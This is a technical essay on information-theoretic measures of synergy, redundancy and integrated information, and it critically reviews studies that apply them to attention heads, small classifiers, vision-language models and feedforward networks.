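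Two small systems show how this can happen. The first is the XOR system above, which contains 2 bits in total. The second has a target of three independent bits, *a*, *b* and *c*. Its first source holds *a*, its second holds a random key, and its third holds the XOR of *a* and that key, so the second and third together also determine *a*. The sources store *b* and *c* in the same way, with the roles rotated and fresh keys. In both systems, each target bit is available from one source alone or from the other two together. A list of which sources determine each target bit is therefore the same for both, even though the second system contains 3 bits. The list omits the fact that any two target bits in the first system determine the third.

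When the target consists of the three sources themselves, Lyu and colleagues correct the sum by leaving out one of the three linked terms. In their 2025 paper, they show that no rule that adds up only some of the terms works in general for four or more variables.

Matthias and colleagues object to changing the sum because, if the terms for a source do not add up to the information it carries, at least one of them cannot mean what its name suggests. The objection is fair, but the example with the keys shows that the terms need not add up if each one means "information that exactly these groups can recover". So with three or more sources, a synergy term may not be an amount of something that the network contains.

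### Giving up a requirement

The theorems leave a choice of which requirement to give up. Matthias and colleagues think re-encoding invariance is the hardest to give up, since a person's uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature should not depend on whether the forecast is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. According to Liardi and colleagues, Chicharro has argued for giving up this requirement, because the composition of the target may carry meaning that its probabilities do not. For example, if the target is the future state of two separate components, it may matter which bit belongs to which.

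Giving up the identity property is easier to justify, because it concerns one special case and the notion of shared knowledge gives a principled reason to reject it. But giving it up does not resolve the chain rule's conflict with non-negativity and re-encoding invariance, because that conflict does not involve identity.

People who want non-negative terms usually give up the chain rule, and the functions in the table of four targets all violate it. Those who keep it have to accept negative terms, which they usually interpret as misinformation. Suppose both bits in the XOR example are 0 and two people each see one of them. Both people know that at least one bit is 0, which leaves three equally likely cases. The XOR is 0 in only one of them, so this shared knowledge lowers the probability of the correct answer from 1/2 to 1/3. The shared exclusions function gives XOR a redundancy of −0.585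 bits, so its synergy is 0.415 bits instead of 1.

Finn and Lizier's function also satisfies the chain rule, with stranger results. If the target is a copy of the first source and the second source is irrelevant, the function gives 1 bit of redundancy. The three equations then give −1 bit of unique information for the second source and 1 bit of synergy. Finn and Lizier interpret this in terms of which possibilities each source excludes, but such a score is a poor guide to whether two neurons provide information only in combination.

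Liardi and colleagues gave 20 proposed requirements and the known theorems to an automatic theorem prover to see which combinations of requirements remain possible. With two sources and the axioms of Williams and Beer, analysts have to give up only the chain rule. With more sources, they also have to give up either non-negativity or some of the other requirements. No existing function satisfies as many requirements as the known theorems allow, so either better functions are possible or there are conflicts that nobody has found yet.

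### Choosing by purpose

Liardi and colleagues recommend choosing a function according to what the terms are for. The terms should not be negative if they represent information that somebody could transmit or use, but negative values make sense if they represent changes in belief. With noisy data, the function should be continuous, so that small errors in the estimated probabilities cause only small errors in the terms. Riedl and Rosas likewise hold that no function is preferable in every case.

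Choosing the function to suit a study's purpose is sensible, but two studies with different purposes may then measure different quantities under the name of synergy. The approach also works only if researchers choose the function before they see the results, because one of the 19 available functions may well give the answer they were hoping for.

### Two sources and bounds

Using only two sources avoids both the conflict that Rauh and colleagues found and the problem of terms that do not add up. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) gives an explicit formula for this case and reports that it satisfies every axiom and property on the paper's list. That list leaves out the chain rule, and Liardi and colleagues find that one of Lyu and colleagues' functions can give a source unique information even when the other source is identical to it. Dividing a layer's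 neurons into two groups always reduces the layer to two sources, but the synergy then depends on the partition, as Q and the n-cut do.

The safest option is to report upper and lower bounds on synergy instead of a single value. Suppose two neurons carry 0.1 bits each about the network's answer and 0.9 bits together. If no term in the decomposition is negative, their synergy is between 0.7 and 0.8 bits. Under the same condition, two other neurons that carry 0.5 and 0.6 bits separately and 0.9 bits together have a synergy between 0 and 0.3 bits. The first pair has more synergy under every non-negative decomposition, so the pairs can be ranked without choosing one.

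Sometimes the limits are too wide to be useful, as in the copy example, where they run from 0 to 1 bit. An extra assumption can narrow them. Bertschinger and colleagues proved that their function gives the lowest synergy of any continuous, non-negative function that shares their assumption about unique information. This doesn't change the limits for the copy, but it raises the lower limit for AND from 0.19 to 0.5 bits. The upper limit for AND is also 0.5 bits, so all such functions give the same synergy there.

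Limits of this kind do not depend on the redundancy function, if one accepts non-negativity, but they still depend on the choice of sources. In the XOR table, the lower and upper limits coincide for each of the three pairs of sources, yet the synergy changes from 1 bit to 0 when the analyst describes the same two units in different coordinates.

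## Synergy measured in trained networks

Several teams have used information decomposition to look for synergy in trained networks. The best-known study, *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026), ranked the attention heads of language models from most redundant to most synergistic. It reports that the most synergistic heads are in the middle layers, that this pattern develops during training, and that models depend on these heads more than on others.

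### From attention heads to a ranking

The method comes from neuroscience. Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2022), in *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, had found that synergy in the human brain is concentrated in regions linked to complex thought, and redundancy in regions that handle the senses and movement. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues treated attention heads like brain regions:

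1. Give the model one of 60 prompts and let it generate 100 tokens. There are ten prompts in each of six categories, from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue that shows empathy.
2. For every head and every generated token, record the L2 norm (the length) of the vector that the head computes. Each answer yields a series of 100 numbers per head.
3. For every pair of heads, decompose the information that their two norms at one token carry about their two norms at the next.
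4. Average each head's synergy and redundancy over all prompts and all partners.
5. Rank the heads by synergy and again by redundancy, and subtract one rank from the other.

Step 3 uses integrated information decomposition (ΦID), which Mediano and colleagues developed to extend PID to several targets. It classifies information by the form it takes at the current token and at the next one. For example, information that only the pair carries now may be available from one head alone at the next token. Four forms at each time give 16 terms. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues count information as synergy only if it is synergistic at both times, and as redundancy only if it is redundant at both.

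The result only ranks the heads and doesn't measure how synergistic each one is. Suppose three heads have synergies of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 bits and redundancies of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 bits. The last head ranks as the most synergistic, although its redundancy is more than three times its synergy. To compare models, the researchers also rescale each model's layer averages to run from 0 to 1, so the curves show where the peak is but not how large it is.

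### The peak in the middle layers

The team applied this procedure to the heads of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they applied it to the experts, which are alternative MLP blocks. The model uses only a few of these for each token. In all these models, the average rank was highest in the middle layers and lower near the input and output.

They also measured Pythia-1B, whose developers published copies saved during training. The earliest copies showed no pattern across layers, and the peak appeared gradually, so architecture alone does not produce it. But training changes many properties of the middle layers at once, so this result does not show that the peak reflects integration.

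The researchers then built two graphs of the heads, one with synergies as edge weights and one with redundancies. In every model the synergy graph had higher global efficiency (shorter paths between nodes, on average), and the redundancy graph was more modular. Luppi and colleagues had found the same contrast in the brain. The measures themselves may produce part of this contrast. Redundancy resembles correlation. If head *a* closely tracks *b* and *b* closely tracks *c*, then *a* also tracks *c* to some extent, so redundant heads tend to form groups, whereas synergy has no such tendency. Because both studies used the same measures, this difference could make brains and language models look alike even if they were organised differently.

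### Ablation, noise and fine-tuning

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether the ranking matters for behaviour by ablating heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and comparing this with five random orders. They fed the ablated model the text that the intact model had written and measured how far its next-token predictions diverged from the intact model's. The synergistic order caused more divergence than the random orders in all four models tested.

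In another experiment, they added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Accuracy fell most when they added the noise to the most synergistic heads and least when they added it to the most redundant ones.

The paper reports effect sizes only for its fine-tuning experiments, which trained half the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and left the other half unchanged. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half gave higher accuracy on MATH than training a random half (Hedges' *g* of about 1.4) or the redundant half (about 5.0). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs. There were five runs per condition, and a value of 5 means the gap in accuracy was much larger than the variation between runs. It does not show how many more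 problems the model solved.

Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions produced no significant differences. The researchers suggest that this kind of training encourages memorization and that a model can store memorized facts in any head, but they did not test this explanation.

### Two unconnected clocks

It is unclear which redundancy function the study used. Its methods section names I<sub>min</sub> and gives the formula, but Riedl and Rosas describe the same study as using minimum mutual information. Rosas is an author of both papers, which makes the second description somewhat more credible. The software's documentation, Imperial MIND Lab's *Welcome to phyid's documentation!*, doesn't show which function was used, because the software handles both continuous and discrete data. The two functions agree for Gaussian sources with a single Gaussian target, but here the target is a pair of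 norms, so they could give different rankings.

Both functions have a more serious problem. *Considering dynamical synergy and integrated information* (Varley, 2024) compares two systems that each consist of two binary units. In one, each unit alternates between 0 and 1 regardless of the other. In the other, the only thing that persists is whether the units agree. For example, if both are 0, the next state is equally likely to be both 0 or both 1. Only the second system is synergistic in the intended sense, because neither unit alone provides any information about the next state, while the pair provides 1 bit. Yet minimum mutual information gives both systems zero redundancy and 1 bit of synergy.

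I<sub>min</sub> also gives the clocks 1 bit of synergy, because their next state is a relabelled copy of two independent bits.

The narrower definition of synergy in the language-model study makes the problem worse. If we solve all 16 equations with minimum mutual information, the clocks have 2 bits of information that is synergistic at both times, offset by negative terms elsewhere, while the system that preserves agreement has only 1 bit. For any two independent units, the synergistic term is twice the smaller of the two amounts of information that the units' present states carry about their own next states. Two heads with steady norms and no relation to each other would therefore have high synergy and no redundancy.

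The "synergistic core" could thus be a region where heads work independently rather than as an integrated system. A test would be to shift one head's series relative to the other's, wrapping the values that run off the end back to the beginning. This keeps the pattern within each series but breaks the relation between them. If the synergy remained after the shift, it would not be evidence of integration.

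Varley ran this test on 1,000 pairs of brain regions from one person's scans. Shifting often increased the synergy, and the increase had a correlation of 0.97 with how much information the two regions had shared before the shift. Varley concludes that researchers should probably stop using minimum mutual information in its current form. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not describe any comparison with shifted series.

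Synergy does not always increase with interaction, even in simple physical models. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) reports that synergy and redundancy between coupled random walkers both fall as the coupling gets stronger. However, normalized synergy rises with coupling if the researchers intervene on the system instead of only observing it.

A more conservative decomposition does not count the clocks as synergistic. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, define the overlap of a two-source PID as the smaller of its redundancy and synergy. Minimum mutual information has the largest overlap possible without negative terms. A decomposition based on Hi-Fi, a feature-importance method, has no overlap. It assigns no synergy to the clocks and 1 bit to the other system. If its synergy is positive, every non-negative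 PID also has positive synergy.

The zero-overlap decomposition can overstate unique information. Suppose two sources report the same random bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each source independently has a 10 percent chance of error. Neither source is better than the other, but the decomposition gives each of them 0.21 bits of unique information.

### Norms, pairs and tokens

Reducing a head's vector to its length loses most of what the head computes. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so a head that switches between them appears constant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that using only the length is a simplification.

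The norm also depends on how we describe the network. It is measured before the head's output weights, so we can multiply one coordinate of the values by 10 and divide the corresponding output weights by 10 without changing what the model computes. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), which both have length 5, then become (30, 4) and (40, 3), with lengths of 30.3 and 40.1. The head's norm no longer appears constant, so its measured synergy with other heads can change.

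Like any pairwise analysis, the method can miss synergy among three or more heads. It also averages each head's synergy over all its partners, which favours heads that have a little synergy with many others. In a model with 300 heads, a head with 1 bit of synergy with one partner and none with the rest averages only 0.003 bits.

Time-series analysis is harder to justify for a transformer, with each generated token treated as a time step, than for a brain. The analysis ignores how information passes from layer to layer within one token. Heads affect the next token mainly through the word chosen and stored results that later positions can read. The heads' norms may also be predictable just because the text is. For example, a head that responds to quoted speech may stay active until the quotation ends. If two heads respond to persistent but unrelated properties of the text, their norms will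 behave like the two clocks.

The target is the heads' next norms, so the synergy measures information about those norms, not about the model's answer. Two heads could jointly determine whether an answer is correct and still have no synergy on this measure if their norms are unpredictable.

The analysis of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models leaves out the MLP blocks, which contain a large share of the parameters. DeepSeek V2 Lite partly fills this gap because its experts are MLP blocks, and it shows the same peak. The researchers list MLPs as a subject for future work.

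### Synergy or layer position?

The ablation experiments are the best evidence for the ranking because it was computed without ablation results. They show that the ranking helps find heads that matter, but not that those heads matter because they are synergistic.

High-ranking heads are mostly in the middle layers, so ablating them concentrates the removals there. Suppose a model has 40 layers of ten heads, and the 100 most synergistic heads are all in the middle 20 layers. Ablating them removes half the heads in those layers, whereas ablating 100 random heads removes about a quarter of the heads in every layer. If heads in the same layer can stand in for one another, the concentrated ablation could do more harm even if the ranking contained no information about individual heads.

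There is some evidence against this explanation. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite several studies in which language models could lose or skip middle layers with little effect on performance, so damaging those layers does not always do severe harm. But they also cite studies that found middle layers important for generalization, which the MATH experiment may depend on.

A direct control would shuffle the ranks within each layer and repeat the experiments. If the shuffled order did as much damage, the heads' layers would explain the result. The paper describes no such control for either ablation or fine-tuning. Another control would rank heads by how well each head's norm predicts its own next value, because the clock example suggests that this property can be mistaken for synergy.

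If two heads carry some information only jointly, ablating either one destroys it, and ablating the other as well destroys no more of it. Ablating both should therefore do less damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. Redundant heads should show the reverse, because each can replace the other. Ablating heads individually and in pairs would test what the synergy measure captures more directly than removing a quarter of the heads at once.

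Riedl and Rosas call the core causally necessary for abilities that require integration. Their paper repeats the findings without new measurements and shares an author with the original study, so it is not an independent replication.

### Null models

Layers also differ in how much information their heads carry in total, which affects the balance of synergy and redundancy. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, illustrate this with two correlated Gaussian sources and a target that is their average plus noise. Only the amount of noise changes, so one might expect the proportions of the PID to stay the same. With minimum mutual information, they do not:

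| Noise variance | Total information (bits) | Redundancy | Synergy | Synergy as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 26% |

The same relationship looks mostly synergistic when there is little noise and mostly redundant when there is a lot. Dividing by the total information does not remove this dependence on noise, as the last column shows. In random Gaussian systems, the largest part is typically unique information when the total is about 1.4 bits and synergy when it is about 4.3 bits.

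Their remedy is to compare each system with random systems that have the same total information:

1. Compute the total information and the PID of the system.
2. Generate a random system and adjust its noise until its total information matches.
3. Compute its PID, and repeat with many random systems.
4. Report what share of the random systems have less synergy than the real one, and likewise for the other terms.

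This correction can reverse a conclusion. Liardi and colleagues applied it to brain recordings of people who had taken LSD, ketamine or psilocybin. Raw synergy was lower with each drug than with a placebo, but corrected synergy was higher because the total information had fallen so much. The correction also made estimates from different redundancy functions agree more closely. For psilocybin, the correlation between two functions' estimates of the change in synergy rose from −0.44 to 0.79.

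The analyst still has to choose the random systems. Liardi and colleagues warn that the method works well only if these systems meaningfully resemble the real one, and it is not obvious what a random pair of attention heads should look like. Without a correction based on random systems, the middle layers of a language model might rank as more synergistic merely because the norms of their heads are more predictable.

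### Synergy about the right answer

Other researchers have used smaller networks and decomposed information about the correct answer, a target with a clearer meaning than a head's next norm. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks solving multiple tasks* (Proca and colleagues, 2024) examines networks that learn several tasks. Riedl and Rosas summarize this line of work as showing that synergy increases as networks learn more diverse tasks, and that tasks that require combining inputs depend on synergistic neurons. This result is more specific than a peak in the middle layers because it connects synergy to what the task requires.

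Training does not always increase synergy. Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) defined representational complexity as, roughly, the average number of neurons one has to observe together to obtain a piece of information about the label. In networks that classify MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, this complexity fell during training and from one hidden layer to the next. A classifier benefits from making the label easy to read, so its last layers may need little synergy. The opposite trends in these studies are therefore compatible, but they make it hard to treat synergy as a general sign of learning.

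Clauw and colleagues (2024) studied grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later starts to generalize. They found distinct phases in the synergy and redundancy among neurons before generalization began, and they attribute grokking to synergistic interactions. The timing means synergy could be an early sign of grokking, but it does not show that synergy causes it.

Representational complexity depends on the redundancy function. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, propose two scores that do not. If a layer's neurons *X*<sub>1</sub> to *X*<sub>*n*</sub> jointly carry I(*X*; *T*) bits about a target *T*, then

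degree of redundancy = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> I(*X<sub>i</sub>*; *T*) / I(*X*; *T*)

degree of vulnerability = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> I(*X<sub>i</sub>*; *T* | all other neurons) / I(*X*; *T*)

The degree of redundancy is the number of single neurons that can supply an average piece of the information, and the degree of vulnerability is the number it cannot do without. Both run from 0 to *n*. In these examples, all bits are fair and independent unless they are copies:

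| Sources and target | Redundancy | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of the target | 3 | 0 |
| Three bits; the target is their XOR | 0 | 3 |
| Two bits; the target is a copy of both | 1 | 1 |
| Two bits; the target is their XOR | 0 | 2 |
| The same two bits after a 45-degree rotation | 2 | 0 |

Two independent channels no longer count as synergy. But the scores are only averages, so a mixture of redundancy and synergy can also produce values near 1. The scores depend on the choice of units too, as the last two rows show.

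Gutknecht and colleagues tested the scores on small MNIST classifiers with three hidden layers of five neurons each. Vulnerability fell during training in every layer of all ten networks. They also ablated single neurons and compared the resulting loss of accuracy with each neuron's contribution to the vulnerability. The rank correlation was 0.72 over all neurons, and 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 within the three layers. Layer position cannot explain the correlations within layers, so this experiment has a control that the study of language models lacks. Common measures of a neuron's importance, such as the size of its weights, mostly did not predict the loss of accuracy.

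They also trained networks with one randomly chosen neuron of a layer switched off at each step. This reduced the layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold and left accuracy almost unchanged. Ablating one neuron in that layer then lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percent on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9 percent in ordinary networks. So networks can perform about equally well with very different vulnerabilities, as those of Filan and colleagues did with very different n-cuts.

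The score may be uninformative in larger layers, because it cannot show which groups of units matter when the network can lose any one unit without performing worse. In a network trained to reproduce photographs of faces, with up to 2,048 units per layer, vulnerability was practically zero in every layer when the narrowest layer had 128 units.

### Images, questions and reasoning steps

Two studies from 2026 decompose a network's inputs or its written reasoning, so they don't have to choose units inside the network. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, studied 26 models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. The sources are the picture and the text, and the target is the model's own answer, whether right or wrong. To measure what one source contributes alone, they replace the other with noise.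 They use the redundancy function of Bertschinger and colleagues, which does not count independent channels as synergy.

Redundancy and information unique to the picture were small throughout. Models relied heavily on synergy for two of the four sets of questions. For the other two, one of which concerned medical images, they relied less on synergy and more on the text alone, and accuracy was typically 20 to 30 percent lower. Model families also differed consistently in how much they combined the picture and the text. LLaVA-1.5 developed this ability mainly in the second stage of training, when it is trained to follow instructions about pictures.

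This synergy measures only how the answers depend on the inputs, so it can't show whether the network has parts. Answering "What colour is the car?", for example, requires both the picture and the question, however the network combines them. A network with entirely separate vision and language modules that meet only at the last step would show as much synergy as a thoroughly integrated one if both gave the same answers under the same conditions.

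In *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026) decompose the information that paragraphs of a model's written reasoning carry about its final answer. They call a step repetitive if its information is mostly redundant with the earlier steps. Their index was more than 10 points more accurate at detecting repetitive steps than the alternatives they tested. More repetitive reasoning was also longer. The units are pieces of text, so the results provide little evidence about the network's structure.

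The study's example of high synergy also shows that an intuitive idea of synergy can differ from the formula. In the example, one step computes 3*x*, another computes 2*y*, and the answer is 3*x* + 2*y*. If *x* and *y* are independent fair bits, the four possible sums are 0, 2, 3 and 5. Each sum then identifies one pair of values, and the function that Halder and colleagues adopt gives the answer zero synergy. Synergy appears only when different pairs of values can give the same sum.

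### A criterion for emergence

Riedl and Rosas want researchers to use synergy to decide when an AI system's behaviour is emergent, meaning more than the sum of its parts. Their criterion is that behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They describe three ways to test for it:

- Emergence capacity: compute the synergy that each pair of parts carries about its own joint future, and take the median over all pairs.
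- Unique information: choose a feature *V* of the whole system, and check whether it predicts the system's future in a way that the individual parts do not.
- Practical criterion: compute how well *V* predicts its own future, and subtract what each part predicts about it.

The practical criterion uses only mutual information, so it needs no redundancy function:

Ψ = I(*V<sub>t</sub>*; *V<sub>t+ℓ</sub>*) − Σ<sub>*k*</sub> I(*X<sub>k,t</sub>*; *V<sub>t+ℓ</sub>*)

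Here ℓ is the time lag. A positive value counts as evidence of emergence, but a negative value is inconclusive because information shared by several parts is subtracted more than once.

Riedl applied the capacity and practical tests to groups of ten language-model agents. Each agent proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The only feedback was "too high" or "too low". Both scores were above zero. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but the combination did. Riedl also checked whether the agents' own persistence over time could account for the scores, and repeated the analysis with a second redundancy measure. The study of attention heads describes neither precaution.

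The practical criterion still depends on the choice of *V*, and it does not require the parts to interact. Suppose *V* records whether the two unconnected clocks agree. Both clocks flip at every step, so *V* never changes and carries 1 bit of information about its own future. Neither clock alone carries any about *V*, because the other may show either value. Ψ is therefore 1 bit, and the clocks count as emergent. If *V* is instead the state of one clock, Ψ is 0.

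## Integrated information and other scores for the whole network

A PID needs a target, and with more than a few units it has too many terms to compute. Some researchers instead compute a single score for a whole set of units. The best known is integrated information, or Phi. The weaknesses of the simpler scores help explain its form.

### Total correlation, neural complexity and O-information

Total correlation is the sum of the units' separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

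*C* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> H(*X<sub>i</sub>*) − H(*X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X<sub>n</sub>*)

Total correlation is zero when the units are independent. Three copies of one fair bit have 1 bit of entropy each and 1 bit together, so their total correlation is 2 bits. Two independent fair bits and their XOR also have 1 bit of entropy each, but 2 bits together, so their total correlation is 1 bit.

The dual total correlation is the joint entropy minus whatever each unit holds that the others do not determine:

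*B* = H(*X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X<sub>n</sub>*) − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> H(*X<sub>i</sub>* | all other units)

*B* is 1 bit for the three copies and 2 bits for the XOR triple. *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2019) defines the O-information as *C* − *B*, which is +1 bit for the copies and −1 bit for the XOR triple. A positive value indicates mostly redundancy and a negative value mostly synergy.

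Tononi, Sporns and Edelman introduced neural complexity in *A measure for brain complexity* (1994). They wanted a score that is high when small groups of units are nearly independent but large groups are not:

Σ<sub>*k*</sub> [ (*k*/*n*) *C* − average total correlation of groups of *k* units ]

where *k* runs from 1 to *n*. The table compares the three scores, in bits, on systems of four fair bits.

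| System | Total correlation | Neural complexity | O-information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four copies of one bit | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Three independent bits and their XOR | 1 | 1.5 | −2 |
| Two separate pairs of copies | 2 | 1.67 | 0 |

Neural complexity has the same value for the copies and the XOR system. Rosas and colleagues found that it closely tracks *C* + *B*, the overall strength of dependence, and so cannot distinguish redundancy from synergy. Riedl and Rosas think the word "integration" blurs the same distinction, since people use it both for parts that act as one and for different parts that cooperate.

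The last row is a bigger problem for anyone looking for modules. The two pairs are independent of each other, yet together they have the highest neural complexity in the table. Most ways of choosing two units out of four split the pairs, and averaging obscures the one division that keeps both pairs intact.

O-information has a similar limitation. It adds up over independent subsystems, so an XOR triple next to three copies of another bit scores 0, the same as a system with no dependence at all. Its magnitude also grows with system size, so a system of 99 independent bits and their XOR scores −98, although a single constraint links the bits. An older score, the redundancy-synergy index, requires a target. According to *Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence* (2024), it equals the O-information for three variables but generally not for more. The index is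 −1 for the four-bit XOR system, whichever bit is the target.

Reversible changes to individual units leave total correlation and O-information the same, according to *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026), so rescaling a neuron does not affect these scores, but mixing units can change them. For example, if we replace the third bit of the XOR triple with the XOR of all three, we can still recover the original, but the new third bit is always 0 and both scores become zero. The same review warns that these scores are hard to estimate for continuous data. In noise-free networks, total correlation is also usually infinite when one continuous activation follows exactly from the others, so researchers have to round the activations or add noise.

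### The cut that loses least

Phi avoids the problem of the two separate pairs by looking for the weakest place to cut. It comes from integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness, but Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, treat it more generally, as a measure of how far a system combines independent parts with joint behaviour. The simplest version, "whole-minus-sum", works as follows:

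1. Compute how many bits the system's present state carries about its next state.
2. Cut the units into two groups. Compute the same quantity for each group on its own, and subtract both from the total. The result is the loss.
3. Do this for every cut, and divide each loss by the entropy of the group with less entropy.
4. Choose the cut with the lowest ratio. Phi is the loss at that cut, without the division.

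A small group has little information to lose, so without the division the search would favour cutting off single units. The n-cut divides by volume for the same reason. For continuous activations, however, entropy depends on scale, so rescaling a neuron by a factor of 10 changes its entropy by 3.3 bits and can change which cut has the lowest ratio.

Three example systems each have four binary units that copy one another at every step. In the first, *a* and *b* copy each other, and so do *c* and *d*. The second is a chain in which *b* copies *a*, *c* copies *b*, *d* copies *c*, and *a* takes a new random bit. The third is a ring, which is the same as the chain except that *a* copies *d*. Every link that crosses a cut adds 1 bit to the loss.

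| Cut | Two pairs | Chain | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* from *bcd* | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| *b* from *acd* | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *c* from *abd* | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *d* from *abc* | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| *ab* from *cd* | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| *ac* from *bd* | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| *ad* from *bc* | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **Phi** | **0** | **1** | **2** |

The pairs and the ring both carry 4 bits from one step to the next, but only the pairs can be cut without losing any of that information. Phi therefore detects a separation that neural complexity does not.

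Finding the weakest cut takes a lot of computation because the number of possible cuts grows exponentially with the number of units. Four units can be cut into two groups in 7 ways, and 20 units in 524,287 ways. Mediano and colleagues describe a shortcut by Toker and Sommer, who use graph modularity or spectral clustering to pick a few promising cuts and compute the loss only for those. This works for hundreds of nodes, but the resulting Phi can be too high if the weakest cut is not among them.

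### Feedforward networks

In a feedforward network, signals pass only from earlier layers to later ones. The chain is an example, and its whole-minus-sum Phi is 1. Under IIT, however, every feedforward network has a Phi of zero. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, explain that a cut in the theory's third version removes one group's influence on the other but leaves the reverse influence intact. In a feedforward network, we can always choose to remove the influence of later units on earlier ones. The cut then loses nothing, because later units have no influence on earlier ones.

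The same reasoning gives zero Phi for image classifiers, a single pass through a transformer, and a feedforward network that computes XOR, even though the XOR's two inputs have 1 bit of synergy about the output and no unique information. For such a network, zero Phi reflects only the lack of feedback and does not show that the network's parts have separate functions. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, class feedforward networks as aggregates, along with heaps of sand and groups of people. But removing a grain of sand from a heap doesn't affect what the other grains do, whereas removing one input of an XOR leaves the other with no information about the output.

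High Phi doesn't rule out separate functions either. Every unit in the ring has an obvious function, which is to pass on its neighbour's value. Phi can also be high in a very simple system. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) discuss a two-dimensional grid of inactive logic gates, whose Phi grows without limit as the grid gets larger. They suggest describing a system by several quantities, including how much its structure varies over time, instead of by Phi alone.

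Hanson and Walker object that Phi depends on how somebody labels a system's states. Suppose two bits, *a* and *b*, swap values at every step. Each affects the other, so a cut in either direction loses 1 bit. The same four states can also be described by *p* = *a* XOR *b* and *q* = *a*. Swapping then leaves *p* unchanged and changes *q* to *q* XOR *p*. Because *p* never depends on *q*, cutting the influence of *q* on *p* loses nothing, so Phi is zero even though the system has the same states and transitions as before.

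They conclude that a measure of consciousness should give both descriptions the same value. That requirement seems too strong for a measure of organization, because a score that depended only on transitions between whole states could not measure how units affect one another. A defender of Phi could also point out that circuits built to these descriptions would have different wiring. But Phi clearly fails the invariance test if a change of units counts as a mere rewriting.

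### When generated text becomes input

A language model that generates more than one token is no longer purely feedforward. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so the last layers at one step affect the first layers at the next. This is like linking *d* back to *a*, which turns the chain into the ring. Every one-way cut of the ring loses at least 1 bit, whereas some one-way cuts of the chain lose nothing.

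Phi can therefore be zero for a model that answers immediately and positive for the same model when it writes out its reasoning first. Phi also depends on what counts as part of the system and on the time step. Excluding the written text from the system makes the network feedforward again. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues treat each generated token as one step, but acknowledge that time in a transformer can be defined in several ways.

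Even with the text included, information goes from later layers to earlier ones only through the chosen token. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each token carries at most 15.6 bits, and a cut that removes this feedback can lose no more than that. If the loss is measured in bits, Phi per step therefore cannot exceed 15.6 for any model with this vocabulary, regardless of its size or how complex its layers are.

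Feedback changes how a system behaves over time. *Directed Cycles as Higher-Order Units of Information Processing in Complex Networks* (2025) compares cycles of nodes in simulated random networks. Once activity settled, a feedback cycle's past states carried significantly more information about its current state than a feedforward cycle's did. Those networks passed signals between nodes directly, without a bottleneck like the single token.

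### Six versions that disagree

The choice between one-way and two-way cuts is one of many in defining Phi. Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, classified possible versions by how they split the system (5 options), which probability distributions they compare (12) and how they measure the difference (7), which gives 420 combinations. Requiring a few attractive properties reduced these to a handful.

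Mediano and colleagues compared six measures in simulations. They began with two units, each receiving 0.4 times the sum of both units' previous values, plus random noise. They then made the noise in the two units more and more similar.

| Measure | What it is based on | As the noise becomes more similar |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum | Information lost by cutting | Falls below zero |
| Stochastic interaction | Uncertainty gained by cutting | Rises without limit |
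| Integrated synergy | Synergy of the parts about the future | Falls to zero |
| Decoder-based | Accuracy lost in decoding the past if one ignores links across the cut | Falls to zero |
| Geometric | Distance to the nearest system without those links | Stays the same |
| Causal density | Average information flow between parts | Falls to zero |

For the same two units and the same change, one measure rises, four fall and one stays the same. No two of the six measures agreed in every analysis.

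The measures agreed better on rankings. Among six networks of eight nodes, the fully connected network ranked last on every measure, and the one-way ring ranked first or second. However, for several measures, the ranking had a correlation of about −0.4 with a standard index of how complex the wiring is. The ranking also depended on the overall strength of the links. At the strength used in the comparison, the ring had a higher whole-minus-sum Phi than two networks that earlier researchers had optimized for high Phi. With weaker links, the optimized networks ranked highest.

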